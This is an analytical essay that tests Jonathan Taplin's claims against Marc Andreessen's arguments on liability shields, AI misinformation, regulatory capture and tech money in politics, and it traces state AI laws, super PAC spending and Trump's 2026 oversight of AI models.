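Taplin blames much of what went wrong with social media on the liability shield, which left platforms with little reason to stop lies and abuse. He expects AI to make the problem much worse by producing lies itself.

He names the wrong law, though. He told Sheffield that the shield came from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Bill Clinton signed in 1998. That act protects platforms when their users infringe copyright, provided the platforms remove the material on request. Protection from libel suits comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Clinton signed in 1996. The mistake matters for the remedy, because repealing the copyright provision would not expose Facebook to any new libel suits.

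The history of Section 230 also complicates Taplin's point about incentives. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Congress wrote Section 230 partly so that companies could remove bad material without taking on that risk. Taplin is right that the law left them free to do very little, but without it some might have stopped moderating altogether. AI companies may not have this protection. Section 230 covers what other people post, and its two main sponsors have said that it doesn't cover text a chatbot writes. If the courts agree, AI companies already face the liability that Taplin wishes Facebook had.

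Andreessen, a longtime Facebook director, drew the opposite lesson from the same years. He grants in the June essay that any platform will restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he thinks that once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists will demand more and more censorship, and he calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". He considers the problem worse for AI than for social media because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

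Andreessen's worry about a small group deciding what AI may say is serious, and Taplin should share it, since he complains about two men controlling social media. But the slippery slope toward more restrictions on speech has not proved inevitable. Musk cut Twitter's moderation sharply in 2022, before Andreessen wrote, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking program.

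Taplin's prediction for the 2024 election was no more accurate. He told Sheffield that AI would flood social media with so much misinformation that nobody could know whether anything was true. He compared a room of a hundred Russian trolls, who have to sleep, with an AI that could write a million different posts in four hours. AI fakes did appear, including a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Taplin was right that lies would become easier to produce, but he seems to have overlooked that producing them was already easy and that getting people to notice and believe them was harder.

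### Who actually wants regulation?

In September 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer invited Musk, Zuckerberg and other technology executives to Washington to discuss AI rules. Taplin called the meeting "shadow play" and told Sheffield that the executives "don't really want regulation" and never had.

Andreessen had argued in June that some chief executives want AI regulated. He compared the campaign for regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists opposed alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers gained because the ban removed their legal competitors. The Baptists in his comparison are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only a large company can afford to follow. He says the bootleggers usually win, and that the biggest American banks grew even bigger after the banking reform of 2010.

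Both men assume that the executives' public statements are self-serving, and each has some evidence. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in May 2023 to require licenses for powerful AI systems. A month later, Time reported that his company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. Both actions could serve OpenAI's interests, since licensing can keep rivals out and weaker rules can save the company money.

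Andreessen has a point that regulation can favor large companies. After Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites dropped many of their smaller technology suppliers and Google's relative share grew. But this is more an argument against badly designed rules than against rules in general, since a law can exempt small companies. Andreessen is also an investor who would profit from a lack of regulation, so his motives are as open to question as those of executives who would profit from it.

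### Is slowing AI down "a form of murder"?

Taplin seems never to have answered Andreessen's claim in the manifesto that deaths which a faster AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". The objections below are not his. The claim needs three premises:

1. AI will save more lives than it costs.
2. Rules delay those benefits without preventing comparable harm.
3. Causing such a delay is morally like killing.

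Whether AI saves lives on balance depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a rule delays it by one year. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the rule would break even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 8,000. If AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the rule would have to lower that chance by about one in 140. Andreessen can skip this calculation because he treats the risk as zero, so his murder claim depends on his argument about the toaster. But nobody knows whether a year's delay would lower the risk, and it might raise it if a less careful developer used the year to get ahead.

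The premise about rules is too broad, because different rules delay different things. Most of what Taplin asks for would not delay a cure. Paying novelists and banning robots that choose their own targets would not stop doctors from using AI to read mammograms. Testing requirements do cause delay, but doctors also learn from the tests which systems work. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women found that radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44% less reading. The trial took years, and nobody could be sure of the benefit before it.

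Regulators can restrict one company's driverless cars without stopping the technology. On 24 October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its rival Waymo kept operating, and by its own figures its cars have had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Other restrictions are much broader, and Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. Decades of caution about it probably caused deaths, because coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have.

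Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. If Andreessen denies this when he compares regulation to killing, he condemns himself too. His firm could have put its $4.5 billion crypto fund into drug research, and by his reasoning it murdered whoever the drugs would have saved. A better version of his argument is that a legislator who bans a treatment stops others from helping, like a bystander who holds back a lifeguard. That can be a terrible thing to do. But if the bystander honestly but wrongly believes the lifeguard will drown more swimmers than he saves, people would usually call it a mistake, or at worst negligence, rather than murder.

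## Was Taplin right about how Andreessen would use political power?

In September 2023 Taplin correctly predicted that Andreessen would work against Joe Biden's re-election. He was wrong to predict the same of all four Technocrats, and mostly wrong to say they wanted nothing to happen in politics. He also claimed that technology companies' money in both parties would block strong regulation. That claim has held up fairly well in Congress but less well in the states, and in 2026 the White House began restricting AI models.

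Taplin told Sheffield that the four men had changed sides once they realized that "total gridlock" protected their fortunes. Because Biden was trying to toughen antitrust policy, he said, they would all be "full out against Biden". He told ScheerPost that both parties would protest loudly if anyone tried to break up Google or Meta, because both were "in the pocket of the big companies". He thought states might have to regulate instead, as California had with car emissions and privacy.

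### Four men in the 2024 election

Musk fits the prediction best. He endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million on the election, mostly through a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't give them to a candidate. The super PAC paid for Trump's voter outreach in the swing states, according to WBUR (2024).

Andreessen was harder to predict because he had raised money for Democrats and endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016. He and Horowitz announced their support for Trump on 16 July 2024, five days before Biden left the race. According to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, Andreessen spent $5.5 million to elect Trump and then helped Musk recruit staff for the Department of Government Efficiency, the new administration's cost-cutting project. In October, Horowitz told employees that he would also donate in support of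 Kamala Harris.

Thiel had given $1.25 million to help Trump in 2016 and about $15 million to JD Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, but he refused Trump's request for money in 2023 and stayed out of the 2024 race. He still gained an ally in the White House, because Trump chose Vance as his running mate.

Zuckerberg endorsed nobody. In August 2024 he complained to Congress that Biden's officials had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid, and after the election Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. In 2023 Taplin had described men like Zuckerberg as people no politician could stop, but in January 2025 he told Rupar and Benson that the technology billionaires courting Trump were "craven cowards bowing down and kissing the ring".

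Taplin therefore got two of the four right. His explanation also has a problem. He called the Google antitrust trial "a line in the sand" for these men, but Trump's Justice Department had filed that case in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook two months later, also under Trump. After Trump returned to office, his officials took the Facebook case to trial. Meta won, but anyone who backed Trump to end the antitrust cases had misjudged him.

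### Andreessen's reasons

Eleven days before the endorsement, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy was the greatest threat to technology start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". They turned Andreessen's older theory that regulation protects incumbents into a plan for political spending. Their firm would support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who didn't, "regardless of party" and of their views on other issues.

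In the podcast where they endorsed Trump, the two partners complained about Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust, as Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* recounts. They also objected to Biden's proposal to tax very rich people on gains in assets they had not yet sold. Such a tax would be costly for venture capitalists, who can hold shares in private companies for a decade. This objection fits Taplin's point about taxes well.

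Andreessen later put more weight on AI. In a 2024 account quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, he said Biden's officials told him at meetings in Washington that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" that the government would control and protect from competition. He asked how they could control a technology that was mostly mathematics. In a January 2025 interview quoted by Mind Matters, he said they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to AI. These are one participant's recollections of private conversations, so the wording is hard to check. Biden's actual policy was much milder. His October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

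In an interview with The Free Press, Andreessen said he'd had to rebuild his worldview over six years. He credited the political theorist James Burnham, who warned of rule by a class of expert "technocrats", the same word Taplin uses for Andreessen.

### Gridlock and the states

Andreessen and the others wanted Congress to pass a law on crypto, and it did. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 set federal rules for stablecoins, which are digital coins meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The industry had asked for such rules, and 18 Democratic senators voted for them. The law supports Taplin's claim about money in both parties but counts against his claim about stasis, because people who wanted only gridlock should have been happy with a Congress that did nothing.

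Congress had not acted on AI, which left the states free to do so. In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test models that cost more than $100 million to train and held them liable for certain catastrophic harms. Andreessen's firm, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it, saying it covered only the largest models and might miss dangerous smaller ones. Taplin could reasonably cite the veto as an example of the influence he had described, though nobody can show that lobbying decided it.

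A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws are weaker than SB 1047, but they came from the kind of state Taplin had said might have to act.

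The companies then had a reason to want Congress to act. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, if the companies had controlled both parties as firmly as Taplin said, the ban should have done better. *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* reports that Congress also left a ban out of that year's defense bill, and says an overwhelming majority of Americans oppose one.

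Trump tried to get around Congress with an executive order. Signed on 11 December 2025, it told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order, Trump also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The Contrarian's *The Great AI Sellout*, a hostile commentary, points out that a president can't cancel state laws by himself. Congress has to override them, or a court has to strike them down.

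### What the super PAC bought

By then, Andreessen and Horowitz had helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that the PAC targets tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. The group wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws.

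The two partners had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By the April filing, each had given a total of $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave $25 million. The network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. This closely matches Taplin's picture of technology money going to both parties.

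The money achieved little in competitive races. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a New York Democratic primary. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and told supporters that he would not take his cues from either side of the AI industry (Fortune, 2026).

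In the November general election, the network's biggest bet was Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts three competitive general-election races for the network, all of which it lost. Sataua also lists as competitive a Florida race that the network's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won. The network finished with more than $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

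These losses do not prove that voters rejected accelerationism. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, by Gage's account, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Voters did reject data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but a voter can oppose a data center because of its electricity use without having a view on AI safety rules.

Taplin's claim could also hold even if the money doesn't win elections, since a politician who fears an expensive campaign may give way before it starts. Crypto is the best example. Fairshake, a super PAC that a16z helped fund, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the industry's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it, and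 that such defeats reduce the fear. Fairshake still won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite. Those wins are weak evidence of its power over voters, but the winners may feel they owe it something.

Taplin did not foresee that AI money would also fund the push for regulation. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. According to Gage, super PACs on Andreessen's side spent $27.9 million and their opponents spent $44.4 million. Andreessen could say that this confirms his theory that some supporters of AI regulation are "bootleggers" who stand to profit from it.

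### Trump changes course

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. By the spring of 2026, his administration was intervening in AI more directly than Biden's had. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House then opposed the company's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from about 50 companies to 120, citing security.

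In May, Trump was about to sign an order creating a government system for testing advanced AI models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, helped talk him out of it. This is the best single piece of evidence for Taplin's view of how such men use their access.

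Their success did not last. In June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that this was a licensing system in practice.

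Critics enjoyed the reversal. Techdirt published *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate About Biden’s*, and 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* used "decel," the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow AI down. The government Andreessen helped elect ordered a company to withdraw its products, though he had said he feared a government that would decide what AI companies could do.

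Techdirt goes further and infers that Andreessen never cared about AI policy, only about access and power. The outcome doesn't show that, because he may have misjudged Trump, as many donors misjudge candidates. He also got much of what he wanted on other issues, including a friendlier policy on crypto and no tax on unsold assets.

The June order also counts against Taplin if his claim is that money prevents any kind of regulation. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that money keeps Congress from passing strong laws. Officials took Anthropic's models off the market without a new law and allowed them back 19 days later. Neither companies nor the public can depend on rules like that. Governing this way also gives companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with the president, which is closer to what Taplin complained about in 2025 than to what he predicted in 2023.

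### Does Andreessen speak for start-ups?

Andreessen answers the charge of self-interest by saying that he defends small companies against large ones. Taplin dislikes the same large companies, so the two men seem to share opponents. But Techdirt objects that Andreessen has spent years on the board of Meta, which it considers the company most hostile to "little tech". Andreessen's firm has also invested in OpenAI and Musk's xAI, neither of which is small, and OpenAI's president is one of the super PAC's largest donors.

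These ties are documented, but they don't establish his motive. A venture capitalist makes money when start-ups grow, so Andreessen can both believe in Little Tech and profit from it. The bills his side opposed are better evidence of his motive, because few start-ups come near their thresholds. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

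His firm did have a serious argument against SB 1047. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to modify, and those companies might stop releasing models if they could be liable for what others did with them. That argument is much weaker against the RAISE Act, which mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The remaining objection is that 50 different state laws would burden small companies most. Congress could meet it with one national law as strict as New York's, but Leading the Future wants a light national law.
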